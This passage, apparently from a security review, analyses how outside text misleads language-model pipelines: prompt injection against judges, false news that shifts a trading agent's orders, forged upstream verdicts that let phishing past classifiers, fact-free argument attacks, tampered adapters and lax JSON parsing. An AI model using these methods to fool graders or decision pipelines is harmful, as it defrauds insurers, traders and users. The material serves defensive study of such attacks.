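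Wu and Lim didn't give the same 510 cases to a model that writes text, so they can't show that Jev's typed output explains its resistance. They don't claim that either type of model is safer than the other.

Other evidence suggests that the output type isn't enough by itself. GPT-4o-mini had to choose from a fixed list of verdicts and still cleared a third of the malicious records that carried a false claim of authority. Birur and colleagues' attacks on GPT-6 Luna succeeded more often through a typed interface than through a chat one, although the prompts also differed. One kind of injected command flipped 92.0% of Jev's correct decisions in Hu and colleagues' tests.

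A typed model might still have an advantage because it writes nothing before it decides. In Keuper's schema, the summary and the lists of strengths and weaknesses came before the overall rating. Injected praise could therefore make the review text favourable, and the model would then choose a rating to match. Keuper didn't test whether putting the rating first would weaken the attack.

Training is a good explanation for why the best-known phrases fail. Every direct override in the security logs failed against GPT-4o-mini. Pandey and Bhujang also used older research to build a simple simulation of the model, which predicted that undefended overrides would succeed 92% of the time. They think developers have since trained models to reject such phrases. Something similar may have happened with Jev, but TypeSafe AI hasn't published its training data. The evidence on whether training models to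 reason helps is mixed. Every text tested at Indeed failed against o4-mini, but Li and colleagues found no consistent advantage for reasoning models in their assessment of judges.

The success of an attack probably depends heavily on the task. GPT-5 resisted attacks in research papers but not in student programs, though the attacks and prompts also differed. In the pairwise tests by Li and colleagues, attacks succeeded in about 70% to 74% of cases when the models judged summaries, but in only 28% to 31% when they judged logic, mathematics or factual knowledge. A judge can check whether the answer to a maths problem is wrong, while the quality of a summary is partly a matter of opinion.

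The injected text's relevance to the task may also explain part of the gap between Jev and the graders. When a user asks an agent to look something up, dispatching an ambulance is a poor response whatever the injected text contains, so the safe action is much more probable from the start. But a line in a paper that calls the paper excellent addresses the question a grader has to answer, and a rating one step higher is often defensible. Wu and Lim tested a weak version of this idea by describing the injected text as directly related to the material around it. This raised the probability of the attacker's tool by 0.003 compared with a neutral introduction, far below the 0.02 they had set in advance as the smallest effect of practical interest. But the description didn't make the request itself more relevant, so the test doesn't rule out an effect of real relevance.

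Two experiments would help separate the explanations. One would give the 510 cases to a text-writing model that had to choose from the same three actions. The other would have Jev rate Keuper's 1,000 papers with the same injected texts. If Jev's ratings moved as much as GPT-5-mini's, the task would explain Jev's resistance better than the output type or training.

None of these explanations justifies treating Jev as safe from an attacker who can optimise his text. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) reports that common injections changed none of Jev's correct answers in 10,240 paired tests, but that a single optimised text could flip many decisions on documents it had never been tried on. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested a judging service on Alibaba's cloud platform. Standard attacks had little effect, but optimised text with a long ending raised the scores substantially.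 An insurer that tests only known injections will therefore learn how its pipeline handles careless attackers, and it will need a separate test with an attacker who adapts.

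## False facts and one-sided arguments

Outside text can change a score without containing any instruction, either by stating something false about the case or by arguing that the known facts support a different answer. A filter that looks for commands would miss both. A model that relies on a false fact may also be responding sensibly to the information it received, whereas following a hidden instruction is plainly a mistake.

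### Three comments on one claim

Suppose the burst-pipe file contains a plumber's invoice dated two days before the customer says the leak began. The model reasonably gives the claim a `fraud_risk` of 61, and the claim goes to a handler. Then somebody adds a comment through the portal, the score falls to 22 and the insurer pays. Here are three comments that might have this effect.

| Comment | What it adds to the file | Is paying wrong, given the text the model received? |
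|---|---|---|
| An instruction to report a low risk | No information about the claim | Yes |
| A false statement that the plumber has admitted misdating the invoice | A fact that would matter if it were true | Not necessarily |
| An argument that an invoice's date matters less than a detailed description of the damage | A reason to read the file differently, but no fact | Yes, if the claim belonged with a handler before |

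In all three cases, the insurer pays a claim that a handler should have examined. But a careful handler who believed the false statement might have paid too. In that case, the mistake came earlier, when the pipeline let an outsider supply a fact that nobody checked. A model that reasons better might ignore a bad argument, but it can't tell from the file alone whether the plumber admitted anything.

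### Fake news for a trading agent

In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, cite this case and test whether a far weaker attacker, who can only post on public channels, could mislead an automated trader. In this method, which they call information injection, the attacker places false information in data that the model is supposed to use as evidence.

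Their agent runs on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It receives a stock's price and technical indicators, its own holdings and buying power, and a news feed. In a single call, it returns a JSON object with an action (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares and the prices at which to close the position. The study covers 15 US stocks and about 10,000 simulated decisions. An attack counts as successful if the agent changes its action or the number of shares.

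| Text added to the news feed | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One concrete false report | 79.1% |
| Invented technical indicators | 64.8% |
| The same conclusion attributed to several sources | 61.6% |
| A few selected indicators, with a request to use only those | 52.5% |
| A general claim that sentiment has turned | 50.7% |
| All false or slanted information | 61.7% |
| Prompt injection | 13.8% |

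Random variation doesn't explain these figures, because the agent changed none of its decisions in 150 repeated requests without an attack. The two categories overlap, though. A request to use only certain indicators is partly an instruction, and a general claim about sentiment contains hardly any fact. One of the four kinds of prompt injection tried to misuse tools that this agent didn't have. Excluding it raises the prompt-injection rate to 16.2%, which is still far below the rate for information.

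Two short false reports changed the decision for all 15 stocks in all ten repetitions. One announced the arrest of the company's chief executive, and the other the resignation of a finance chief who had admitted inflating revenue. The agent's job was to trade on news, so selling the stock or cancelling a purchase would have been reasonable if either report had been true.

Two further tests suggest that the agent was reasoning from the false reports and wasn't just confused by extra text. With 22 kinds of invented event, 87% of the changed decisions matched the direction the event implied, such as buying on good news. The agent also checked whether the news was relevant, though it had no way to check whether it was true. Only 7% of decisions changed when a report named a different company from the one the agent was deciding about.

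### Signs of credibility

The wording of a false report mattered as well as its content. When Wang and Saxena removed either the attribution to a source or the words that marked urgency from the report of the chief executive's arrest, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, although the report still claimed the arrest. Presenting the news as unconfirmed weakened the attack but didn't stop it.

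They conclude that the agent responds to surface signs of credibility and not to verifiable evidence. That seems a little harsh, because it is sensible to give less weight to an unattributed rumour, and one of the phrases they treat as an attribution also states a fact, that trading was halted. The weakness is that an attacker can invent the attribution as easily as the rest of the report. The result comes from a single stock, with five runs for each wording, so it shows that such cues can change the agent's decision but not how often they do.

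For the insurer, a comment that cites an inspection report and a reference number is no better than one without them until somebody has looked up the number.

When Wang and Saxena added between 12 and 240 other headlines to the feed containing the false report, the attack still succeeded in all 60 runs. But the added headlines were general market commentary and none contradicted the report, so the test doesn't show what the agent would do if the company had published a denial.

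### Larger models and teams of agents

Wang and Saxena also tested five of their strongest texts on larger OpenAI models, with five stocks and three runs of each. Two of the five texts were concrete false reports, so that column counts twice in the average.

| Model | False report | General sentiment | Invented indicators | Several sources | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
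| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

GPT-4o never acted on the invented indicators, which contradicted the real ones in its input. The false reports, which nothing in its input contradicted, worked almost as well on it as on the smaller model. GPT-5 resisted the false reports better. It ignored the reported arrest on the two stocks that it would otherwise have left alone, but on the other three, the report changed between 33% and 100% of its decisions. It also acted on the invented indicators more often than either of the other models. The samples are small and GPT-5 is more than a year old, so the table is weak evidence about the newest models, but it does show that a more capable model isn't automatically safer here.

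In a separate test, Wang and Saxena placed 12 strong texts in the feed as ordinary headlines. These changed 46% to 72% of the decisions of four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the lowest. When the same texts came at the end of the feed under a label that marked them as adversarial, they changed none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's decisions. The researchers changed the label and the position together, so the effect of each is unknown. A real attacker would not label the post, and a test that does can make a model look immune. The study's main figures also come from labelled texts, so they may understate the danger.

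Sharing the work among several agents is another possible defence. Wang and Saxena tested three arrangements on eight stocks. The single agent changed its action in 75% of attacked runs.

In the first arrangement, a news analyst passes its assessment to a risk reviewer, which passes its own to the trader. The attack succeeded in 28% of runs. In the second, three analysts look at fundamentals, technical indicators and sentiment, and another agent combines their views for the trader. This reduced the attack's success rate to 9%. In the third, three analysts debate for two rounds and the trader reads the whole exchange. The attack succeeded in 74% of runs, so debate offered almost no protection. All the debaters had read the same false report, so their agreement was not independent confirmation, but the trader treated it as if it were.

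The arrangement with the 9% rate may not have recognised the news as false. In every run, the false claim appeared in the output of one of the intermediate agents, but the trader received a cautious summary and didn't act on it. A true report of an arrest would contain the same words, so this team might ignore real news as well, which would leave little reason to have it read the news. Wang and Saxena did check that the team wasn't simply trading less than the single agent, but on ordinary news both traded only one of the eight stocks. That is too little to show how the team would respond to a genuine emergency.

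### What a simulated trader can show

The 62% success rate is an average over the researchers' choices and doesn't predict the rate for any particular product. Wang and Saxena wrote the agent themselves, in 130 lines of code, to represent the simple agents that retail investors might use. A real service might check where a news item came from, limit the size of an order or ask the customer to confirm it. The success rate also depends heavily on conditions that vary between deployments, and it ranged from 34% to 87% depending on the stock. In a test on five stocks, switching the agent from aggressive to conservative lowered the rate from 70% to 28%. Invented indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have held and 12% when it would otherwise have bought, although this comparison involves different stocks.

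Whether a changed trade loses money depends on how prices move afterward. In a replay of two months of real prices for six stocks, a steady supply of false good news made the agent place orders worth about $16,000 each time, out of $20,000 in buying power. The victims ended up $1,309 better off on average than without the attack, because one of the stocks had risen sharply and most of the others had also done well. A campaign of false bad news cost them $309 on average. The replay assumed that the agent's own orders didn't move the price, so it can't show what would happen if thousands of agents acted on the same post. The insurer, by contrast, loses money on every fraudulent claim that gets through.

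### Forged verdicts

A forged verdict is a false claim that an earlier check in the pipeline has cleared the case. It can imitate the pipeline's own messages, as some prompt injections do, but it doesn't have to contain an instruction.

Li and colleagues tested forged verdicts when they compared Jev with other judges. Each model classified 100 phishing emails as phishing or legitimate. Without an attack, Jev caught 62 of them, about as many as two GPT models, while three GLM models caught 77 to 81. The researchers then added data fields stating that earlier checks had found the email harmless. Of the emails Jev had flagged, 19% got past it with one forgery, 24% with a forged verdict from an upstream moderation service, and 29% with both.

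The last column of the table below includes both the emails each model missed without an attack and those the two forgeries got past it.

| Model | Caught without an attack | Flagged emails that passed with both forgeries | Phishing emails that passed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 62 of 100 | 29% | About 56 of 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64 of 100 | 33% | About 57 of 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 of 100 | 28% | About 56 of 100 |
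| Three GLM models | 77 to 81 of 100 | 8% to 11% | About 25 to 32 of 100 |

Jev and the two GPT models would therefore let through more than half of the phishing emails, and most of those would have passed even without forgery. Noise doesn't explain the attack's effect on Jev, because Jev never changed its classification when the researchers repeated an email unchanged. But Jev's rates are based on only 62 emails, and the 95% confidence interval for the 29% is 18% to 40%.

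Forged fields that gave a verdict on the email, such as a spam check that had found nothing, got 10% to 13% of flagged emails past Jev. Forged fields that only claimed authority, such as an administrator's approval, got 3% to 5% past it. This fits the idea that Jev uses the field as evidence. It would be reasonable for a model to rely on a genuine spam check, so the fault lies in the pipeline, which lets the sender's text pass for a field that only the pipeline should fill in.

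One sentence falsely describing an email as a training example made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing emails it had caught before, but had no effect on Jev.

The same forgeries got no harmful requests past Jev in the moderation task. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of task. In moderation, the model can check the text against a rule because it only has to decide whether the text matches a listed hazard. Identifying a phishing email requires weighing the sender, links, urgency and tone together, which leaves more room for an outside verdict to influence the decision.

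This explanation is plausible, but it is based on only one holistic task, and the two tests also used different decision rules. A message passed the moderation test only if it stayed below the threshold on all four questions about harm, whereas the attacker had to change only one answer in the phishing test. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues would need to test the phishing question with a stricter rule or the moderation questions with a simpler one.

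Fabricated evidence can also be visual, which matters to an insurer that accepts photographs. *VisualJevBench* (Zeng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) altered images without changing the correct answer, for example by adding misleading annotations. After these changes, up to 69.6% of Jev's correct decisions became wrong.

### Arguments that add no facts

Wang and colleagues, the group behind *Same Facts, Different Decision*, wanted to know how far an outsider can move a model without adding any fact at all. Their attack, called LEVER, relies on a definition that separates manipulation from a legitimate change of mind. They write the correct decision as

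$$D^* = R(F)$$

where $F$ stands for the facts of the case and $R$ for the rule, meaning the available answers and the test that the question applies. Only the record and authorised sources may supply or change the facts. A change of decision is legitimate if an authorised change in the facts accounts for it, and any other change is a manipulation.

If an outside comment changes neither $F$ nor $R$, then $D^*$ stays the same. A model that was right before the comment and decides differently afterwards must be wrong, so the researchers can count errors without judging each new answer on its merits.

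Wang and colleagues define manipulation by who wrote the text, regardless of whether it is true. If a neighbour correctly pointed out something in the file that the model had overlooked, and the score improved, they would still call it manipulation. This doesn't affect their success rates, because they attacked only decisions that were already correct.

LEVER's comments contest a decision at one of four points, which Wang and colleagues adapted from theories of argument. In the file with the misdated invoice, they might look like this:

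| Point of contest | What the comment does | Example in the claim file |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Gives a fact in the record a different meaning or weight | Treats the invoice's date as a minor detail |
| Inference | Adds a reasoning step or an exception | Argues that a wrong date matters only if the price also looks wrong |
| Criterion | Reinterprets the test that the question applies | Argues that "fraud" should cover only invented damage |
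| Alternative | Presents a wrong answer as the better-supported one | Argues that the file fits a careless customer better than a dishonest one |

None of these comments adds a fact about the claim. A comment saying that the plumber had mistyped the date would add one, so it would fail LEVER's check. The check is done by a separate language model, which is given the record, the question and the comments, but not the correct answer or the attack's results. It rejects any comment that states a new fact, contradicts the record, rewrites the question, claims authority or tells the model under attack what to answer.

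### How often arguments worked

Wang and colleagues used 100 questions from each of three public datasets. MuSR contains long stories with multiple-choice questions, BoolQ contains passages with yes/no questions, and SST-5 contains film reviews, which Jev had to rate on five levels. The table counts only margin flips, which are flips clearly past the decision boundary. Its last column shows how many of these passed a second check for new facts by a model not used in the attack.

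| Dataset | Correct decisions flipped | Flips confirmed as fact-free |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 44 of 67 | 40 |
| BoolQ | 20 of 91 | 16 |
| SST-5 | 11 of 58 | 9 |
| All | 75 of 216 (34.7%) | 65 (30.1%) |

In one example from SST-5, a sarcastic review says that frat boys would enjoy the film most. After the addition of two outside comments that described this as praise, Jev's rating rose from 0.50 to 2.01 on a scale from 0 to 4. The application had labelled both comments as external, and the question was only about the original review.

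Jev was much more vulnerable on the long stories in MuSR than on the other two datasets, which supports Li and colleagues' view that holistic judgments are easier to shift. Wang and colleagues also tried a note, based on Hu and colleagues' benchmark, in which an observer names a wrong answer without giving a reason. The note flipped half of Jev's correct decisions on MuSR and none on BoolQ. Much of the effect on MuSR may therefore come from mere disagreement, while Jev changed its correct BoolQ decisions only when given an argument.

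LEVER flipped between 47% and 67% of the correct decisions made by five other typed models, compared with 15% to 31% of Jev's on the same questions. Among three versions of a model called kev, the rate fell from 62% for the smallest to 48% for the middle one, but was about the same for the largest, at 47%.

These rates probably understate what a well-equipped attacker could do, because a fairly small model, Gemma4-12B, wrote the comments. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-6 Luna instead, the share of confirmed flips on a subset of 59 questions rose from 34% to 58%. A writer given only a general request to be persuasive, without the four points of contest, produced 5 flips on the same subset, compared with 21 for the full method. It tended to invent facts, which the check then rejected.

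### JevOut and the facts it adds

An earlier attack had a much higher success rate. In *JevOut*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) added short, natural-sounding background sentences to questions from seven datasets to steer the model toward one particular wrong answer. The attack succeeded on 61.4% of Jev's 508 correct decisions and on 64.9% to 73.2% for three other systems. A single sentence written without that answer in mind led Jev to it in only 2.2% of cases, so extra text alone doesn't explain the result. Even when Jev had given the correct answer a probability of at least 0.9, the attack succeeded 45.5% of the time.

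Xu and colleagues allow an added sentence to contain a relevant fact, as long as the original answer stays correct. Three people independently reviewed 250 successful additions. For 91.6% of them, a majority found that the addition read naturally, preserved the correct answer and contained no decisive evidence for a different one.

Wang and colleagues ran JevOut's code on their own three datasets and checked the results against their stricter standard. JevOut succeeded in 125 of 221 cases (56.6%), but 99 of those successes added a new fact, and only 24 passed the whole check. Those 24 are 10.9% of all cases, against 30.1% for LEVER, so Wang and colleagues claim that LEVER is 2.8 times as effective. The comparison is clearest on MuSR, where both attacks faced identical questions and 40 of LEVER's 44 successes passed the check, compared with 2 of JevOut's 40.

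Two human annotators confirmed the difference in a blinded audit of 30 random successes from each attack. Both found a new fact in 17 of the JevOut samples and in none of the LEVER samples. Their agreement was good (Cohen's kappa of 0.78).

These results are consistent with Xu and colleagues' own review, because the two groups asked different questions. Xu and colleagues asked whether an addition changed the correct answer, while Wang and colleagues asked whether it contained any new fact. For example, a sentence about the weather would add a fact to a story about lost keys without changing where the keys are. If the model then gives a different location, it has made a mistake, but the flip fails Wang and colleagues' check. The 10.9% is therefore better read as the share of attacked decisions that JevOut flipped without adding facts. The share it turned into errors could be anywhere between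 10.9% and 56.6%.

Wang and colleagues also asked the annotators whether the added text would change the correct decision. The answers could have narrowed this range, but the annotators hardly agreed, with a kappa of 0.08 that rose only to 0.14 after clearer instructions. Spotting a new fact is apparently much easier than deciding whether it should matter, which is a good reason to prefer an attack that adds no new facts when measuring errors.

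The 2.8 figure is less useful as a ranking of the two attacks, because JevOut was not designed to avoid new facts and a real attacker would have no reason to avoid them. When Wang and colleagues switched off LEVER's fact check, its flips on the 59-question subset rose from 21 to 30. An insurer has to deal with text that adds new facts and text that doesn't. The results for text without new facts show how much of the risk would remain if the insurer could verify every factual statement in a file.

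### Does a new reading change the question?

Comments about the criterion were LEVER's most effective kind, accounting for 62% of the successes that needed only one comment. A critic could object that these comments change the rule. If a comment persuades the model that "fraud" covers only invented damage, the model is answering a different question and may be answering it correctly. LEVER's check doesn't resolve this objection, because it rejects comments that rewrite the question but allows comments on how to interpret its wording.

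This objection changes little for the insurer when the question is clear. The insurer chose the question and a claimant has no authority to replace it, so a correct answer to the claimant's version is still an error.

The objection is stronger when the question is vague. The dataset's "correct" answer may then reflect only one of several reasonable readings, and some of the flips come from an unclear question rather than a model error. For example, people also disagree about whether a sarcastic remark in a film review deserves a 0 or a 1.

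The attack can flip decisions even without contesting the criterion. When Wang and colleagues repeated it on 58 questions without those arguments, it flipped 15 decisions, about a quarter, compared with 20 for the full method. The difference could be due to chance.

An insurer can leave less to argue about by writing out the criterion. "Is the invoice dated before the reported damage?" is much harder to dispute than "Is this claim suspicious?", which invites debate about what counts as suspicious. Wang and colleagues recommend explicit thresholds and definitions for this reason. They also tested Jev on 18 records whose correct answers a program could compute from a rule, and its answers followed 11.9% of the unauthorised comments. Those comments were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapted the text might do better. A question that precise may not need a language model, because ordinary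 code can compare two dates. The insurer presumably bought the model for questions it couldn't reduce to a rule, and arguments work best on those questions.

Some outside arguments are honest and could improve a decision. Jev got 80 of the 300 original questions wrong, and an honest comment might have pointed out something it had missed. Wang and colleagues attacked only correct decisions, so their results don't show how often honest comments would help. Their proposed defence, the Provenance Gate, lets only authorised sources change a decision, so it would also block helpful comments unless an authorised reviewer took them up.

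## Errors and tampering between the model and the action

A pipeline can make the wrong decision even when its model answers correctly. Other components choose the facts the model sees, write the question it answers, and turn its answer into a number for the decision rule. A mistake in any of these steps, or an attacker who controls one, can cause the pipeline to pay a fraudulent claim, for example.

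### What each adapter has to preserve

The extraction adapter turns documents into the facts that the model reads, and those facts must be faithful to the source. Suppose the customer with the burst pipe reports a leak on 7 April, and the plumber's invoice is dated 05/04/2026, meaning 5 April. The adapter reads the month first and records 4 May. The invoice now appears to postdate the leak, so the record contains no obvious discrepancy, and the model returns a `fraud_risk` of 22, which is reasonable for the record it received.

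The question adapter must word each question so that "yes" means the same thing as it does in the decision rule. Suppose the insurer uses Jev and multiplies the probability of "yes" by 100 to get `fraud_risk`. The rule is written for the question "Is this claim suspicious?" If the adapter asks "Is this claim free of suspicion?" instead, Jev might correctly give a fraudulent claim a probability of 0.05. The program would then compute a `fraud_risk` of 5 and pay the claim. Schema wording can make a model choose the wrong answer, but here the model's answer is right and the code applies the wrong meaning to it. The handlers would soon notice if the adapter reversed every question, because honest claims would score around 95, but they probably wouldn't notice one reversed question among thousands.

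The interpretation adapter must pass the model's answer to the current request on to the decision rule. Suppose the claim scores 22 on Monday. On Tuesday, the insurer learns that the customer has claimed for the same floor from another company, and a new request would return 85. But the adapter stores answers by claim number to save money, so it finds Monday's 22, a genuine score for an older version of the file, and the insurer pays.

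### DICE

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, broke each of these relations on purpose in a pipeline built around Jev. They describe the pipeline as

$$s = E(x), \quad q = Q(s, \pi), \quad r \sim J(\cdot \mid s, q), \quad e = I(s, q, r), \quad y = F(e, \pi)$$

The extraction adapter $E$ turns the source $x$ into a state $s$, and the question adapter $Q$ uses the state and the policy $\pi$ to write a question $q$. Jev returns an answer $r$, the interpretation adapter $I$ turns it into evidence $e$, and the decision rule $F$ produces the decision $y$. In each experiment, the attacker could replace the output of one adapter but could not alter the source, the policy, Jev, the decision rule or the log of requests and answers.

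An attack counted only if the decision was right without it and wrong with it, and if, in both cases, Jev correctly answered the request it received. The last condition excludes ordinary model errors.

The extraction study used synthetic records about eligibility for a permission. In six cases where the correct decision was to refuse, the researchers postponed an expiry date by at most five days, trying up to five changes per case. Jev then correctly judged the altered records eligible, and the pipeline granted all six permissions. Because the researchers searched for a date that worked, the result doesn't show how often an arbitrary change would succeed.

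For the question study, Dong and colleagues wrote 12 cases from different domains, each failing one of the policy's requirements. The altered question listed the same requirements but asked whether to withhold permission, while the decision rule still treated "yes" as approval. Eleven cases ended in a wrong approval. They didn't count the twelfth because Jev answered the altered question incorrectly.

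The interpretation study used 12 records that had been eligible until an update, such as a suspension, made them ineligible. The adapter passed on Jev's genuine answer about the earlier version of each record, and the pipeline wrongly approved all 12.

The table shows the check that stopped each attack, and how many unaltered cases the same check let through.

| Adapter | Wrong approvals without the check | Check | Wrong approvals with the check | Unaltered cases accepted |
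|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 6 of 6 | Compare the extracted facts with the source | 0 of 6 | 33 of 36 |
| Question | 11 of 12 | Require that "yes" means approval | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Interpretation | 12 of 12 | Match the answer to the current request | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Of these checks, only the comparison with the source blocked correct decisions. It rejected 3 of 36 faithful versions of the records, which included paraphrases and renewals, although the pipeline had decided all 36 correctly. If an insurer's check made mistakes at the same rate, it would send 500 of every 6,000 claims that qualified for automatic payment to handlers unnecessarily. The true rate could be much higher or lower, since the 36 versions describe a small set of related records. Dong and colleagues recommend responding to a rejection by extracting the facts again or asking a person, rather than treating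 it as a refusal.

Checks that sound similar to these failed. When a language model checked whether the altered question was equivalent to the policy, it let through all 11 wrong approvals and rejected 2 of the 12 legitimate questions. The altered question contained every requirement, so the checker missed only what a "yes" would do. Confirming that Jev's answer was genuine didn't stop any of the attacks on interpretation, because the answer was genuine. An auditor who saw only that answer and its original request also missed all 12, since neither contained the later update.

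The checks also can't replace one another. All six altered dates still led to approvals when the pipeline asked a standard question and used Jev's answer directly but made no comparison with the source.

Dong and colleagues repeated the attacks on 36 further cases with six kinds of rule, and every attack produced a wrong decision. The explicit checks stopped all of them, but the researchers didn't measure how many honest cases these checks would reject. This time the language-model checker rejected the reversed questions, which were worded more directly, so it doesn't always miss a reversal. When the researchers sent the original requests five more times, the extraction and interpretation attacks worked every time, and the question attack worked 95% of the time.

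These results show that a genuine, correct answer from the model isn't enough to justify the final decision. They don't estimate how common such failures are, because the researchers wrote the cases so that one change could reverse the decision and gave the attacker control of an adapter without showing how he would get it.

### Reading the number

The parser can change a score even without an attacker. Each row below gives an answer that should send the claim to a handler, but the insurer pays the claim instead if the other field meets its condition.

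| What the model returned | What the parser does | Value in the decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| A draft with a `fraud_risk` of 22, then a final answer with 61 | Takes the first JSON object | 22 |
| One object with `fraud_risk` twice, first 61 and then 22 | Keeps the last value | 22 |
| A `fraud_risk` of 0.7, meaning 70% | Reads it as 0.7 out of 100 | 0.7 |
| A `fraud_risk` of `true`, meaning fraud | Converts it to a number | 1 |
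| A `fraud_risk` of `null` | Fills in zero | 0 |
| An `estimated_loss` of "12.500", a European way to write 12,500 | Reads the point as a decimal point | 12.5 |
| An `estimated_loss` of 4,000 pounds, worth $5,200 | Drops the currency | 4,000 |
| An `estimated_loss` of 40,000 | Clips it to a maximum of 5,000 | 5,000 |

Constrained decoding would prevent some of these errors, such as `true` in a numeric field, but it can't identify the currency or scale of a valid number.

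When a model adds remarks around its JSON, developers commonly take the first object. In their study of graders for student programs, Sahoo and colleagues used a search pattern that extracts this object and discards the surrounding text. The parser then repairs small faults, such as single quotes and trailing commas, and checks that all five scores are present and within range. A draft would pass those checks as easily as a final answer. If a model quotes an object from the document it is assessing, the parser might even read a score that the document's author wrote. Promptfoo's *LLM Rubric*, the documentation of a tool that grades text with language models, warns that objects in scratch work can confuse the parser before it reaches the verdict, and advises developers to turn off the grader's reasoning output. The insurer could also accept only answers that consist of a single object and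 nothing else.

A repeated field name is harder to spot because the answer is still a single object. Python's standard JSON reader, *json*, keeps the last value and raises no error, according to its documentation. The JSON standard recommends unique names but doesn't specify how a program must handle duplicates. If the insurer's payment software kept the last value and its monitoring software kept the first, the payment software would act on 22 while the monitor displayed 61.

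The same reader accepts `NaN` ("not a number"), which the JSON standard doesn't allow. Comparing `NaN` with a number using `<` or `>=` always gives false, so the effect depends on how the programmer wrote the rule. The insurer's rule pays only if `fraud_risk < 30` is true, so it sends a claim with a `NaN` score to a handler. A rule that sends claims to a handler if `fraud_risk >= 30` and pays all others would give the same results for every ordinary number, but it would pay this claim.

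Libraries that check types can also convert values without reporting it. The *Conversion Table* in the documentation for Pydantic, a Python library for validating data, lists the conversions it makes by default. A whole-number field accepts `true`, which Python treats as 1, so a model that answers `true` to mean fraud gives the claim one of the lowest possible scores. The same field accepts a decimal only if it has no fractional part. If the insurer switches to a model that returns probabilities of fraud, 0.7 causes an error that stops the program, but 1.0, which means certain fraud, becomes a score of 1, and the program pays the claim.

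Numbers sent as text cause similar trouble. By default, Pydantic converts a string to a decimal number if it contains only digits with at most one point between them. It therefore rejects "12,500", which is safe, but converts "12.500" to 12.5, even if it meant 12,500. Deleting all commas first would turn "12,50", a European price of twelve and a half, into 1,250. Pydantic's strict mode rejects both text and `true` in numeric fields, so it is the better choice for a number that triggers a payment. It still doesn't establish whether 0.7 means 70% or whether 4,000 is in pounds, so the schema has to name the unit and give the currency its own field.

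A parser could multiply any value of 1 or less by 100, on the assumption that it is a fraction. This turns 0.7 into 70, but it also turns a genuine score of 1 out of 100 into 100, which sends a very safe claim to a handler. Rejecting values in an unexpected format is simpler, and the rejections show that the model has started to answer differently.

Python's JSON parser turns `null` into `None`, and comparing `None` with 30 raises an error. A developer who suppresses the error with `fraud_risk or 0` restores the default of zero. Clipping can also produce a zero. If it changes a `fraud_risk` of −5 to 0, the pipeline pays the claim, even though a negative score is a sign that something has gone wrong and a person should review the claim.

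Most of the errors in the table favour payment because they produce small numbers, and the insurer's rule approves claims with small numbers. The model could instead return a `legitimacy` score from 0 to 100, with the insurer paying only above 70. A missing value filled with 0, a 0.7 on the wrong scale and a `true` converted to 1 would then all send the claim to a handler. The insurer would have to test the new question, since reversing a question doesn't always reverse a model's answers. It would still need strict checks on `estimated_loss`, because a small number there has to mean a small payment.

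### Retries and what happens after the last one

When a parser rejects an answer, the program often queries the model again. Retrying is harmless after a network failure, which is unrelated to the content of the claim. But an invalid answer may indicate that the model can't assess the file, and retrying discards that evidence.

Suppose a model gives an invalid answer to a doubtful claim 80% of the time, a valid low score 15% of the time and a valid high score 5% of the time. If the insurer sends invalid answers to a handler, it pays this claim 15% of the time. Let $a$ be the probability of a valid low score on one attempt and $b$ the probability of an invalid answer. If the attempts are independent, the probability that the program receives a low score within $n$ attempts is

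$$a\,\frac{1 - b^n}{1 - b}$$

The chance of a low score is 44% with one attempt and three retries, and rises to 75% with unlimited retries. Masking invalid tokens has much the same effect. An attacker could exploit this with text that often makes the model break the format, because each failure gives another chance at a low score.

After one attempt and three retries, 41% of such claims still have no valid answer. If the program then pays these claims, the total share paid rises to 85%. If it sends them to a handler, the share stays at 44%. Reusing the last valid score would bring back the problem of answers from older requests.

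Sahoo and colleagues retried failed requests up to three times and put any that still failed back in the queue, so that almost every program would get a score. That makes sense in an experiment where missing scores could distort the averages. An insurer has a handler who can take the missing cases, so it can retry network failures but send a claim to the handler after the first or perhaps second invalid answer. It should also record the rejected answers, because a sudden rise in their number may be the only visible sign of an attack or a changed model.

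Promptfoo documents one default that fails safely and two that may surprise a developer. A grader's answer normally contains a numerical score and a true-or-false `pass` field. If the grader crashes or returns something unreadable, the test fails, even when the developer has inverted it so that a "no" counts as success. But if the answer lacks the `pass` field and the developer has set no threshold, any score above zero passes, including partial credit of 0.1 out of 1. If `pass` is true and there is no threshold, even a score of 0 passes. Once the developer sets a threshold, a text passes only if its score reaches the threshold and `pass` is either true or missing.

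### Tampering inside a trading agent

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an attacker changes the data that passes between the parts of an automated trader. The tests replayed one October of US share prices for about 100 stocks from the NASDAQ-100 index, with $5,000 of starting capital and no trading fees. An "adaptive" agent chose its own tools and actions, while a "procedural" agent followed fixed steps of analysis, decision and order. Each test changed only one component.

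The table shows total returns for the month without and with the attack. Only false news resembles something an outsider could do by posting text.

| What the attacker changed | Access needed | Adaptive agent | Procedural agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| News and social media posts | Public channels | 11.59% → 5.26% | 5.83% with the attack |
| The agent's own prompts | Inside the system | 7.81% → 0.89% | 0.91% → 0.57% |
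| Saved files of past trades and holdings | Inside the system | 7.81% → 1.88% | 0.99% → −0.17% |
| Holdings reported to the agent | Inside the system | 7.81% → 9.83% | 0.91% → −61.02% |

The largest loss came from a simple false report of the agent's holdings. The procedural agent kept reading that it owned a stock, so it kept selling. The simulation allowed short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and loses money if the price rises. The agent's short position kept growing while the market rose, and its average exposure exceeded six times its portfolio's value.

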